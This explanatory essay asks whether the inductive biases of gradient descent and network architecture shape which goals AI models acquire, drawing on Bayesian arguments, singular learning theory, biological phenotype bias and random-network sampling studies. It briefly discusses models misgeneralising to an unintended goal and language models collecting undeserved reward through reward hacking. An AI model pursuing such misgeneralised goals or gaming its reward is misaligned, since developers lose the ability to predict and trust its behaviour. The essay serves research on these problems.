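# Do the inductive biases of gradient descent constrain which goals AI models can acquire?

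## Why training data does not settle what a model will pursue

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. Someone who draws a straight line through five points on a graph has an inductive bias, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. Every learning method has one. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that one of the basic lessons of machine learning is that every algorithm has assumptions that help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others.

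Developers train a model on some situations and then release it into others, where what it pursues depends partly on which solutions the training process tends to produce. Biology has a parallel in phenotype bias, the tendency of random genetic change to produce some forms much more often than others. People might be able to predict a model's goals in advance if the biases of training are strong and regular, but prediction is much harder if they are weak or depend on accidents of the training run.

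### How training works

A neural network is a long mathematical formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs, such as images or text, to outputs, such as a label, the next word or a movement.

In supervised learning, the training data pair inputs with correct answers, and the loss is a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from those answers. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the result. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing its parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the loss (or, with the sign flipped, most raises the expected reward). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a random batch of data at each step.

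This procedure does not guarantee a unique answer. As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, a large network has an astronomical number of parameter settings that fit its training examples perfectly. These settings give very different outputs on other inputs. Even a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions, so 2,010 parameters are enough to memorise arbitrary labels for a thousand points in ten dimensions.

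The usual safeguard is to test the network on examples held back from training. This catches memorisation, but if the held-back examples come from the same source as the rest, two solutions that behave the same way on that source will both pass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented that, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, the same training procedure could produce many models with equally strong test scores that behaved very differently in use.

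### Two goals with the same score

Suppose a developer trains a household robot in simulated kitchens and gives it a reward of 1 whenever it puts a dirty cup in the sink. In every simulated kitchen, the sink is under the window. A robot that takes cups to the sink earns full reward, and so does one that takes cups to whatever is under the window. More training in kitchens of this kind would not distinguish the two robots, and neither would a test on new kitchens from the same simulator. But in a customer's home with the sink on an inside wall and a sofa under the window, the first robot would take cups to the sink and the second would take them to the sofa.

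Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what decides the matter. Write *S* for the sink goal, *W* for the window goal and *D* for the training data:

$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(D \mid S)}$$

The left side is the odds after training. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before any data or reward is considered, and the second compares how well the two goals fit that data or reward. Suppose the window goal starts out nine times as probable as the other goal, perhaps because windows are big and bright. Both goals fit the ordinary kitchens equally well, so each kitchen multiplies the odds by one. After ten thousand kitchens, the odds are still nine to one, so the probability of the window goal is still 90%.

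Now suppose the developer adds kitchens where the sink is away from the window. The cup ends up in the sink with probability 0.9 if the robot has the sink goal, and 0.3 if it has the window goal, since a robot heading for the window sometimes drops its cup in the sink by luck. Each rewarded episode in such a kitchen favours the sink goal by a factor of three. If the odds start at 9 to 1 against the sink goal, two of these episodes make them even, and five make them 27 to 1 in favour, or about 96%. Thirteen episodes are enough to outweigh even a prior of a million to one against the sink goal. A lopsided prior can therefore be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on whether the training data distinguish the goals.

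Gradient descent does not calculate these odds, and one of the central open questions Levine lists is whether it selects solutions as Bayesian inference would. The two would clearly differ, for example, if the 0.3 were zero, so that a window-seeking robot never hit the sink by accident. Under Bayes' rule, a single rewarded episode would then rule out window-seeking. But a robot already heading for the window would never collect a reward in the new kitchens, so training would have nothing there to reinforce. Something like this happens in practice, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats a model's motivations as the joint product of selection by reward and an implicit prior. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain tricks for collecting undeserved reward because they never tried them.

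### Where the bias comes from

The word "prior" covers several things that people often lump together as "the bias of SGD".

Some of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, the way the formula is laid out before training starts. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, which builds in the assumption that a cup should be recognized as a cup wherever it appears. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that any probability distribution over parameters induces one over functions, so the layout alone makes some functions more likely than others. Even a small detail of the layout can matter. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaced the simple non-linear step inside each artificial neuron with versions learned for particular datasets, and on some tasks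 this improved performance on new data because the networks learned more complex functions.

The optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, adds biases of its own. Quintin Pope's roundup of sixteen papers on the subject describes several. Taking steps of finite size pushes a network towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. The noise from random batches also pushes it there, sometimes even when this makes the training loss worse. Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, has somewhat different biases.

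Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations, as Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog. For a later stage of reinforcement learning, everything the model retains from pretraining is part of the prior. According to *The behavioral selection model*, pretraining still substantially influences how current language models behave after that later stage.

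The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach one kind of object and then another. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, swapping the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences. This path dependence departs from the Bayesian picture, because a learner that pooled the evidence from both stages would reach the same odds in either order.

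Only part of this is due to gradient descent. That part consists of the optimiser's biases, and of order effects to the extent that they result from changing parameters step by step from where the previous stage left them. Architecture and data would also shape the outcome under other training methods. An experiment on networks with random parameters is therefore evidence about architecture, and a striking result from a language model may be due more to its training data than to its optimiser.

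### Three things "constrain" can mean

The strongest claim would be that a network cannot represent a given goal at all. For example, a robot whose camera records only shades of grey cannot sort cups by hue. The prior probability of such a goal is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. But large networks are so flexible that this kind of constraint probably excludes few of the goals people worry about.

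A weaker claim is that the network can represent the goal but is unlikely to acquire it. Wilson calls a preference among solutions that a model can represent a soft inductive bias, and illustrates it by fitting a polynomial with many powers of *x*, adding to the loss a penalty that grows steeply with the power. If the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, even though the polynomial could produce a far more contorted curve. The fit uses higher powers as needed if the data bend. Like the nine-to-one prior, the preference for lower powers matters a great deal until there is evidence against it.

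The goal may also become probable only after long training. The theory behind this possibility is singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures how much room a solution occupies among the possible parameter settings. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε raised to some power λ, called the learning coefficient. In one of Levine's examples, a single parameter *w* with error *w*² gives λ = ½. With two parameters and an error of *a*²*b*², λ is still ½ rather than 1, because every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 has zero error. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simple.

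Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this theory to reinforcement learning. Their measure of failure is regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable. An idealised Bayesian learner that has seen *n* episodes puts most weight on the policy with the lowest value of *n* × regret + λ log *n*. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with some regret can lead early on and lose later. If the better policy costs an extra Δλ in complexity and saves ΔG in regret, the lead changes hands at the *n*\* that satisfies

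$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

With Δλ = 100 and ΔG = 0.1, that happens after about 9,100 episodes. If the difference in regret is only 0.01, it takes about 117,000.

Elliott and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in an ordinary network trained by gradient methods. The network had to steer a mouse to cheese on a small grid, and the cheese appeared unusually often in the top-left corner. In a typical training run, the mouse first drifted up and left regardless of the cheese, then headed for the corner, picking up cheese on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ rose from about 28 to 126 to 329 across these stages. These results fit the theory well, but they come from one toy environment, some other settings skipped the middle stage, and nobody has yet derived SGD's behaviour from the Bayesian formula.

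When two goals earn exactly the same reward, ΔG is zero and the switch never happens. The odds in the kitchen example stayed at nine to one because it treated each goal as a single hypothesis. But a real goal corresponds to a region of parameter settings, and on this theory the odds in favour of the simpler region grow roughly as *n* to the power Δλ, so more data of the same kind would entrench the simpler goal.

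Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, had made the corresponding calculation for supervised learning, with a "simple but misaligned" solution competing against a "complex but aligned" one. Those labels are an assumption, and the formula works equally well with them swapped, so it does not show whether good behaviour is more complex.

### Functions and goals

For the purpose of predicting a model's behavior, its goal is whatever its choices consistently bring about across situations, including situations unlike training. This definition does not describe the model's inner mechanism. *The behavioral selection model* likewise uses motivations to model how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, whether or not any part of the network corresponds to a motivation.

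A system can fail to meet this definition. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It keeps chilling a room that is already too cold, so it pursued a temperature only while its surroundings stayed the same. Brown and Young measured consistency by placing each agent in mazes with two objects, a hundred times per pair, and recording which object it reached first. They then gave every object a single score based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, even though the reward had not required this consistency.

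A robot that carries cups to a pale blank wall might be seeking pale walls, or it might be seeking windows and mistaking the wall for one. Levine notes that the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world, so only a wide range of tests can narrow down the possibilities.

Most of the mathematics of inductive bias concerns functions, and applying it to goals takes an extra step. Many functions count as "takes cups to the sink", including fast, slow and clumsy ones, and ones that go round the table to the left. The prior probability of the goal is the sum of the probabilities of all these functions, so it can be large even if each function is improbable. A goal that is short to state can also require a complex function, as winning at chess does. Pope makes a related complaint about one standard mathematical tool. The tool makes it easy to rank functions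 by how fast they vary, but not by how much learning them "inclines the network towards liking geese".

The same care applies to the word "simple". The best-known general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a fixed programming language and |*p*| is the length of program *p*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. No program can compute *K* in general, so researchers estimate it by compression.

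How simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. The invariance theorem states that, for any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of every object differ by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator between the languages. This constant can be arbitrarily large, although people often cite the theorem to show that the measure is objective. Sterkenburg stresses that, for a particular object, two languages can be chosen to make the difference any size. For example, the window goal is simpler than the sink goal in a language with a built-in command for "window" and none for "sink", but another language can reverse that order. He adds that any working predictor is biased towards simplicity under some description language, so the claim that networks favour simple solutions is almost uninformative unless the measure is specified.

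*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats description length and the learning coefficient, λ, as separate notions of simplicity. The learning coefficient concerns the geometry of a model's parameters, so a goal that takes three words to state in English could have a high λ in a particular network.

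## Evidence from biology that variation is uneven

Evolution by natural selection needs a supply of variants. Random mutations change genes, some of those changes alter the organism, and selection spreads the alterations that lead to more offspring. Biologists have paid far more attention to selection than to the supply of variants. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta et al., 2020) attributes this partly to an assumption that variation is isotropic, meaning that a form is equally likely to change in any direction. If that were true, any lasting trend would have to come from selection. Biologists can now test this assumption directly with computer models and large molecular databases, and it is badly wrong for several kinds of molecule.

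### Genotypes, phenotypes and neutral sets

A genotype is a genetic sequence, and a phenotype is a physical form or trait that results from it. The genotype-phenotype map assigns each genotype its phenotype, much as a neural network's architecture assigns each setting of its parameters a function.

The best-studied map is for RNA, a chain molecule built from four chemical letters. The chain folds back on itself as letters in one place bond with letters in another. This pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, largely determines the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Standard software can predict the secondary structure from the sequence of letters.

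There are 4^*L* sequences of length *L* but far fewer structures, so many sequences fold into the same structure, which biologists call redundancy. A structure's neutral set is all the sequences that fold into it. The structure's frequency is the size of this set divided by 4^*L*, or the probability that a random sequence folds into that structure.

In RNA these frequencies are very unequal, a strong case of phenotype bias. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) cites a complete count for sequences of 20 letters, in which the most common structure was ten orders of magnitude more frequent than the least common. For sequences of 100 letters, the estimated gap is more than fifty orders of magnitude.

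Neutral sets also affect how evolution searches. Salisbury argued that mutation had almost no chance of finding useful proteins, because the possible sequences vastly outnumber all the proteins that have ever existed. As Manrubia and colleagues recount, Maynard Smith replied that working sequences form connected networks. A population can move through such a network one mutation at a time without losing function, and doing so brings new forms within reach.

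### The part of the space that nature occupies

Biologists represent all possible forms as points in a space called a morphospace. An early study of coiled snail shells found that real shells fill only a small part of their morphospace. The missing forms could be ones that evolution has not had time to reach, that selection weeds out, or that mutation rarely produces. We can't tell which from shells alone. RNA is more helpful because researchers can compute what random mutation would produce.

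Dingle and colleagues took natural RNA sequences of six different lengths from a public database and folded them by computer. They grouped the structures into coarse shapes that ignore details such as loop size, so that the same shape would recur often enough to measure its frequency. About 10¹² shapes are possible for sequences 126 letters long, but the 14,318 natural sequences of that length fell into only 68. The researchers then folded between one and five million random sequences of each length, which produced 224 of the 225 shapes found in nature across the six lengths. Although selection had played no part in the random samples, the shapes' frequencies in them correlated with those in nature at between 0.86 and 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

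The figure of 68 out of 10¹² is weaker evidence than it looks, because a database of 14,318 sequences can show at most 14,318 shapes, and related sequences often share a shape by descent. The frequency of those shapes is better evidence. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) note in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that all 68 are among the 96 most frequent shapes. The database could also reflect what researchers like to study, and transfer RNA, a famous molecule, does appear more often than random sampling predicts. But Dingle and colleagues got similar results from a second database, in which structures were inferred by comparing related sequences instead of folding each one.

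### Why simple forms are common

Random sampling shows which forms are frequent but not why. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. A monkey pressing keys at random on a typewriter with *M* keys types a particular 1,000-character text with probability 1/*M*¹⁰⁰⁰. If the monkey instead types into a computer that runs its input as a program, it can produce the 1,000-character text "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character instruction, which has probability 1/*M*²¹. Genes are more like the instruction than the text, since an organism has to develop from them. Repetitive and symmetric forms need fewer instructions, so random changes to the instructions should produce them more often.

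The mathematical version is a bound on the probability *P*(*p*) that a random genotype yields the phenotype *p*:

$$P(p) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(p)-b}$$

Here K̃(*p*) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of *p*, and the numbers *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the phenotype. Johnston and colleagues illustrate the bound with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0. With these values, a phenotype of complexity 4 has a probability of at most 2⁻³, or one in eight, and a phenotype of complexity 14 has a probability of at most 2^−10.5, or about one in 1,450. Ten extra units of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 181.

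This is only an upper bound, because simple forms can also be rare. If the map itself is simple, a complex form must get its details from the genotype. Many positions in the genotype then have to be exactly right, so few genotypes produce that form. But a given process of development may also rarely produce a particular simple form, whose probability is then far below the bound. Common forms therefore have to be simple, while rare ones may be simple or complex. A random genotype still usually produces a form close to the bound, since the forms far below it together have so little probability.

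The bound does not hold everywhere. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) examined an abstract gene network with a 15-bit genotype and a wiring table of 225 random entries. In this network, a complex output can get its details from the table, and simple outputs were no more probable than complex ones. A simplified model of protein folding also showed no bias toward simplicity, possibly because its phenotypes differed in frequency by only one or two orders of magnitude.

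### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on protein complexes, in which several protein molecules stick together at matching patches called interfaces. Their model represents the proteins as square tiles. A 384-bit genome describes up to 16 kinds of tile and gives each edge one of 64 labels, and certain labels stick to each other. The computer places one tile and adds others wherever the edges match, until nothing more fits. The finished shape is the phenotype.

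The researchers then let populations of 100 genomes evolve, giving the highest fitness to shapes of exactly sixteen blocks. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. Seventeen look the same after a quarter turn, and five of those also have all the mirror symmetries of a square. These seventeen are about one in every 770,000 shapes, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Selection explains the sixteen blocks but not the symmetry, because less symmetric shapes were just as fit. The symmetry can be explained by the supply of variants, since more genomes produce symmetric shapes. A shape with four identical quarters can use the same tiles in each quarter, so fewer edge labels have to be right and the rest of the genome can vary freely. When the researchers generated 100 million random genomes, the frequency of each shape closely predicted how often it took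 over in the evolving populations.

Real protein complexes show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues sorted 34,287 of them into 120 bonding patterns and measured the complexity of each pattern by the number of different interfaces it needs. The common patterns needed few interfaces and were highly symmetric. The tiles show that this can happen even when symmetric complexes work no better than others, although selection could also explain it if they do work better. The relation between complexity and frequency was nearly the same for proteins and tiles, but the researchers attributed some of that agreement to chance because the model is so crude.

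They also looked at RNA in finer detail than coarse shapes. Sequences of 30 letters can form about 3 million structures, and 17,603 of these appeared in a database of natural RNA. The natural structures were much more compressible than a typical possible structure, and their frequencies had a correlation of 0.71 with those from random sampling. For the coarse shapes of 100-letter sequences, the correlation was 0.92, though this is based on only 16 shapes.

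Johnston and colleagues' last example is a standard model of the cell cycle in budding yeast, with 60 equations and 156 parameters. They ran it with five million random sets of parameter values and recorded how the concentration of one key protein complex rose and fell. Simple curves were far more common than complicated ones, and the curve of real yeast was both the simplest and the most common. But they drew each parameter from a range between a quarter of its natural value and twice its natural value, which may have biased the sample towards the natural curve.

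### The arrival of the frequent

In the tile simulations, all the sixteen-block shapes were equally fit. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) showed how a common form can prevail over a rare one even when the rare one is fitter.

Suppose a population produces *m* new mutants per generation, and each has probability φ of being a particular form. After *T* generations, the probability that the form has not yet appeared is about *e*^(−*m*φ*T*). Setting this to one half gives the median waiting time:

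$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{m\varphi}$$

To a first approximation, φ is proportional to the form's frequency among all genotypes, so a form that is ten thousand times less frequent than another takes about ten thousand times as long to appear. The formula does not include fitness because selection cannot act on a form until some individual has it.

Suppose the environment changes and two alternatives become fitter than the population's present form. One is common and moderately fit, while the other is rare and very fit. The common form appears early and spreads to the whole population. If no single mutation leads from there to the rare form, the population may stay where it is for a very long time. Schaper and Louis simulated this situation with short RNA molecules, and the common structure usually took over even when the rare one was much fitter. At higher mutation rates the rare structure appeared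 more often, which gave selection more chances to favor it.

How common a structure is only roughly predicts how long a population takes to find it. In the RNA simulations, some globally common structures were more than one mutation away from the starting structure. Sequences that differ by one letter also tend to have similar neighbours, so a population had to drift for longer than the simplest theory predicts before it found a new structure.

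A large neutral set can also help a form when mutation rates are high, because the form loses fewer of its offspring to harmful mutations. It can then outcompete a fitter but more fragile form, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. This effect requires both forms to be present, unlike the arrival of the frequent, in which the fitter form loses because it has not appeared.

Martin and colleagues repeated the race with biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer for *The Blind Watchmaker* to illustrate the power of selection. Each figure grows from nine whole-number genes. Within the range the researchers studied, these genes give 46,118,408 genotypes and nearly ten million distinct figures, whose neutral sets differ in size by more than six orders of magnitude. Much of this difference comes from the ninth gene, which sets the number of rounds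 of branching. A figure with few rounds leaves some of the other genes unused, and each unused gene makes the neutral set seven times larger because it can take any of seven values. Simple figures were still more frequent when the researchers held the ninth gene constant, so that gene is not the whole explanation.

For the race, the researchers gave a population of 500 individuals a mutation rate that produced 0.45 mutants per generation. About one mutation in 100 led to a better figure, and about one in 5,300 led to the best one, so the average wait is roughly 230 generations for the better figure and 11,700 for the best. The best figure was unlikely to become fixed first, whatever advantages the researchers gave the two. Selection still mattered because it ensured that one of the two improvements took over.

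The set-up favoured the effect, because every figure except the starting one and its two rivals was lethal. There may be little bias among more complex biomorphs. About nine million of the ten million figures are each produced by just two genotypes, so they are equally frequent when compared only with each other. Most of the figures that Dawkins discusses seem to be of this complex kind.

The physicist Ard Louis co-authored all these studies of RNA, tiles and biomorphs, but other researchers have also reported the effect. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), cites 2008 work by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, who found that natural RNA molecules tend to have abundant structures and called this the "ascent of the abundant".

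### From one form to the next

An evolving population mutates from the form it already has, so the probability of a form among all genotypes is not quite what matters. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues tested a version of the bound for these steps. It limits the probability that a mutation turns form *x* into form *y*:

$$P(x \to y) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(y|x)-b}$$

K̃(*y*|*x*) is the extra information needed to describe *y* once *x* is known. Given "abb", the string "abbabbabb" needs very little extra information because it is "abb" three times. The extra information is small if *y* resembles *x* or if *y* is very simple. The most likely mutations should therefore leave the form largely unchanged or make it very simple.

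The test covered five models: a daily biological clock, the gene network with random wiring, the growth of seal teeth, the tiles, and simplified proteins. In most of them, transitions that needed more extra information were less probable. Even the gene network showed this pattern weakly, although it had shown no general preference for simple outputs. The results for the simplified proteins were inconclusive. The researchers' predictions of how steeply the upper bound would fall were often wrong, so the bound is more useful for guessing which of two changes is more likely than for estimating the probability of either.

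The tooth model is the most relevant evidence on whether the bias extends beyond molecules. Random changes to its settings produced teeth with few cusps (the raised points on the surface) far more often than teeth with many. Experiments on real mouse teeth found the same bias. Martin and colleagues report that mutations that simplify a tooth are more common than ones that make it more complex, because added complexity requires coordinated changes in several developmental pathways.

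Leaves are another case. *A common developmental program can produce diverse leaf shapes* (Runions, Tsiantis and Prusinkiewicz, 2017) presents a growth model in which small variations produce simple leaves, lobed leaves, or leaves divided into leaflets. On the evolutionary tree of flowering plants, changes in leaf shape tend strongly towards simpler forms. Srivastava and colleagues describe a model by Malone and colleagues (2025) in which a developmental bias towards simple leaves could explain these trends without selection, though this does not show that selection was absent.

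Complexity can still increase, because although each complex form may be improbable, there are many more complex forms than simple ones. If every simple form is a hundred times as probable as every complex one, but complex forms are ten thousand times as numerous, then about 99% of random genotypes yield a complex form.

### What would happen again

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if someone could rerun the tape of life. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues expect that much the same RNA shapes would appear, since their frequencies follow from the physics of folding. More time would add some rarer shapes, but each modest addition takes orders of magnitude longer than the last.

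Researchers can approximate a rerun of evolution in the laboratory by starting with a pool of random RNA and repeatedly selecting the molecules that perform some task. Separate experiments have produced the same structures, including the hammerhead ribozyme, a self-cutting RNA that also evolved more than once in nature. Selection explains why the molecules can perform the task, and Dingle and colleagues suggest that phenotype bias explains why they share a structure when others might have worked, though this remains a hypothesis.

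The five digits of land vertebrates differ from the RNA case. Biologists think evolution happened to settle on five long ago and later development was built around that number. If evolution were rerun, the usual number might be six or seven. The restriction is just as real today, but nobody could have found it by sampling random genotypes before it arose. In machine learning, the maze agents whose final preferences depended on training order are closer to this case than to RNA.

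### Whether "bias" is the right word

In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad objects to the whole vocabulary of bias. A bias is a departure from something expected, and here the expectation is that form can vary equally in every direction. He argues that nobody has proposed how development could achieve that. An animal's shape comes from cells dividing, moving and sticking together, and without those processes it would have no shape to vary. It therefore makes little sense to say that development removes possibilities that would otherwise exist. If limbs cannot grow very long and very thin at once, that is a fact about how limbs grow. He wants biologists to ask which variations each kind of development produces instead of why imaginary forms are missing.

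His criticism is right about some of the more dramatic numbers. Natural RNA occupies 68 of 10¹² shapes, which is surprising only if one expected it to spread evenly over them. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues accept part of the criticism but keep the word "bias", which they define as a non-uniform distribution of phenotypes arising from uniformly random mutations. This definition does not imply that development has interfered with anything. The criticism also doesn't undermine the correlations between random samples and natural frequencies, because they compare two measured distributions and do not assume an even spread.

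### How far selection can override the bias

The traditional argument for the dominance of selection is that fitness differences compound. A variant with a 10% advantage multiplies its numbers relative to its rival by 1.1 each generation, so it can overcome a ten-thousandfold deficit in about 97 generations. As Manrubia and colleagues summarise this view, differences in how often mutations arise should hardly matter by comparison.

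But this calculation starts with both variants already present. If mutations are rare enough for variants to arrive one at a time, the outcome depends on the arrival rate multiplied by the chance that a new variant survives its first few generations. For a small advantage *s*, that chance is roughly 2*s*. A tenfold larger advantage therefore makes up for a tenfold lower arrival rate, but not for one ten thousand times lower. Much of the disagreement is about which situation is typical, and the answer probably varies from trait to trait. Height and similar traits depend on many genes, and populations usually contain plenty of variation in both directions. Johnston and colleagues concede that their argument may not apply there, and that it matters most for the origin of new forms over long periods.

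Critics have also objected that some biases are too small to overcome differences in fitness. This objection is stronger when all the forms appear occasionally than when some are so rare that they never appear, because selection can act only on forms that appear. Yet among the RNA shapes found in nature, whose frequencies span four or five orders of magnitude, how common a shape is in nature still matches how often it turns up in random sampling fairly closely. One explanation is that several structures are good enough for most tasks, so selection keeps the first that works and then refines its sequence.

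The features of genotype-phenotype maps that slow selection can also help it. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations by Greenbury and colleagues (2022), who gave random fitness values to the phenotypes in three realistic maps and made one randomly chosen phenotype the fittest. Large connected neutral sets made it easier to reach that target by steps that never reduced fitness. But a population may not follow such a path even when one exists, and a common, moderately fit phenotype may still hinder it.

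Selection has sometimes clearly overcome a bias in variation. In *Morphological Evolution*, an experiment on evolving robot bodies, the initial random bodies were mostly tree-like, but selection produced more elongated ones within a hundred generations. Mutations mostly simplify mammal teeth, yet over a far longer timescale teeth have become more complex in most groups of mammals, probably because of diet. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues cite evidence that the most complex molars may have taken unusually long to evolve, as one would expect if selection was working against the bias in mutation. In some lineages teeth later became simpler, possibly because diets had become less demanding.

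## Evidence from sampling networks at random

Biologists learned which RNA shapes mutation favours by folding millions of random sequences and counting how often each shape appeared. Researchers can do the same with a neural network by setting every parameter at random, recording the function the network computes, and repeating. The network is never trained, so if some functions turn up far more often than others, gradient descent can't be the reason.

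The rule by which each setting of a network's parameters yields an input-output function is called the parameter-function map. Many settings yield the same function, just as many RNA sequences fold into the same structure. The prior probability of a function *f* is the chance that a random setting yields it:

$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta\sim P_{\text{par}}}\left[f_\theta=f\right]$$

Here θ is a setting of the parameters, *P*<sub>par</sub> is the distribution the researcher draws θ from, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the function that θ yields.

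Even a single artificial neuron computes some functions more often than others when its weights are chosen at random. Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the neuron always outputs 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and it computes "or". If the signs differ, the function also depends on which weight is larger in size, which gives four more functions with a probability of one eighth each. Eight functions output 0 when both inputs are 0, as this neuron must, but it can't compute two of them, "and" and "exclusive or", with any choice of weights.

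### Networks with seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the experiment on a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. Louis is the physicist behind the RNA and tile studies, and the team expected the same upper bound on the probability of complex outputs to apply to networks.

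The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one yes-or-no output. The neurons used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones giving the output for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such strings, and the network could produce almost all of them.

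The researchers drew up to ten billion settings and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. A simple formula with nothing to adjust fitted the ranking well:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

According to this formula, the most common function (*r* = 1) has a probability of about 1.1%, and the rarest has about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. The paper's estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude comes from these two values. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers observed perhaps eight orders of magnitude directly.

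They measured complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind used in file compression, could shorten each string. All the frequent functions had low complexity. The results changed little when they used a different distribution of parameters or other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. A convolutional network that labelled 1,000 small photographs showed a similar pattern. When they trained the small network, it generalised well if the function it had to learn was simple and badly if the function was close to random.

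### Whether the bias survives training

A trained network is a long way from a random one, so gradient descent might erase the prior or replace it with a preference of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities. Let *S* be a set of training data. *P*<sub>B</sub>(*f*|*S*) is the probability of getting *f* by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit *S* perfectly. For any function that fits, it is

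$$P_{\text{B}}(f|S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S}P(g)}$$

*P*<sub>SGD</sub>(*f*|*S*) is the probability that a randomly initialized network computes *f* after being trained on *S* with SGD. Suppose two functions both fit the data and have priors of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Random sampling would find the first function 10,000 times as often as the second, and the experiment tests whether SGD does too.

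In the main test, a network learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection. The researchers identified each function by its answers on 100 other images, so about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions could fit the training data. They estimated *P*<sub>SGD</sub> by training a million networks, stopping each one when it first got every training image right, and counting how often each function appeared. Sampling random parameters until they classified all 10,000 images correctly would take too long, so the researchers estimated *P*<sub>B</sub> by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide.

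The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. On average, the randomly sampled networks misclassified 1.61% of the test images and the trained networks misclassified 1.88%. The methods also agreed, though less closely in some cases, on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

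Another of their results helps explain this agreement. The chance of error varied greatly from image to image, and errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is approximately the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore produce the same functions at similar rates. The agreement is still evidence that SGD and random sampling share a bias, but it is closer to 100 comparisons than to 10³⁰.

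Mingard and colleagues also found differences between optimisers and between training settings, which they call second-order effects. With the Adam optimiser, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

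The gap was much larger when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the random samples. Functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of *P*<sub>B</sub> but only 24.3% of *P*<sub>SGD</sub>, so most trained networks had learned functions that random sampling almost never produced.

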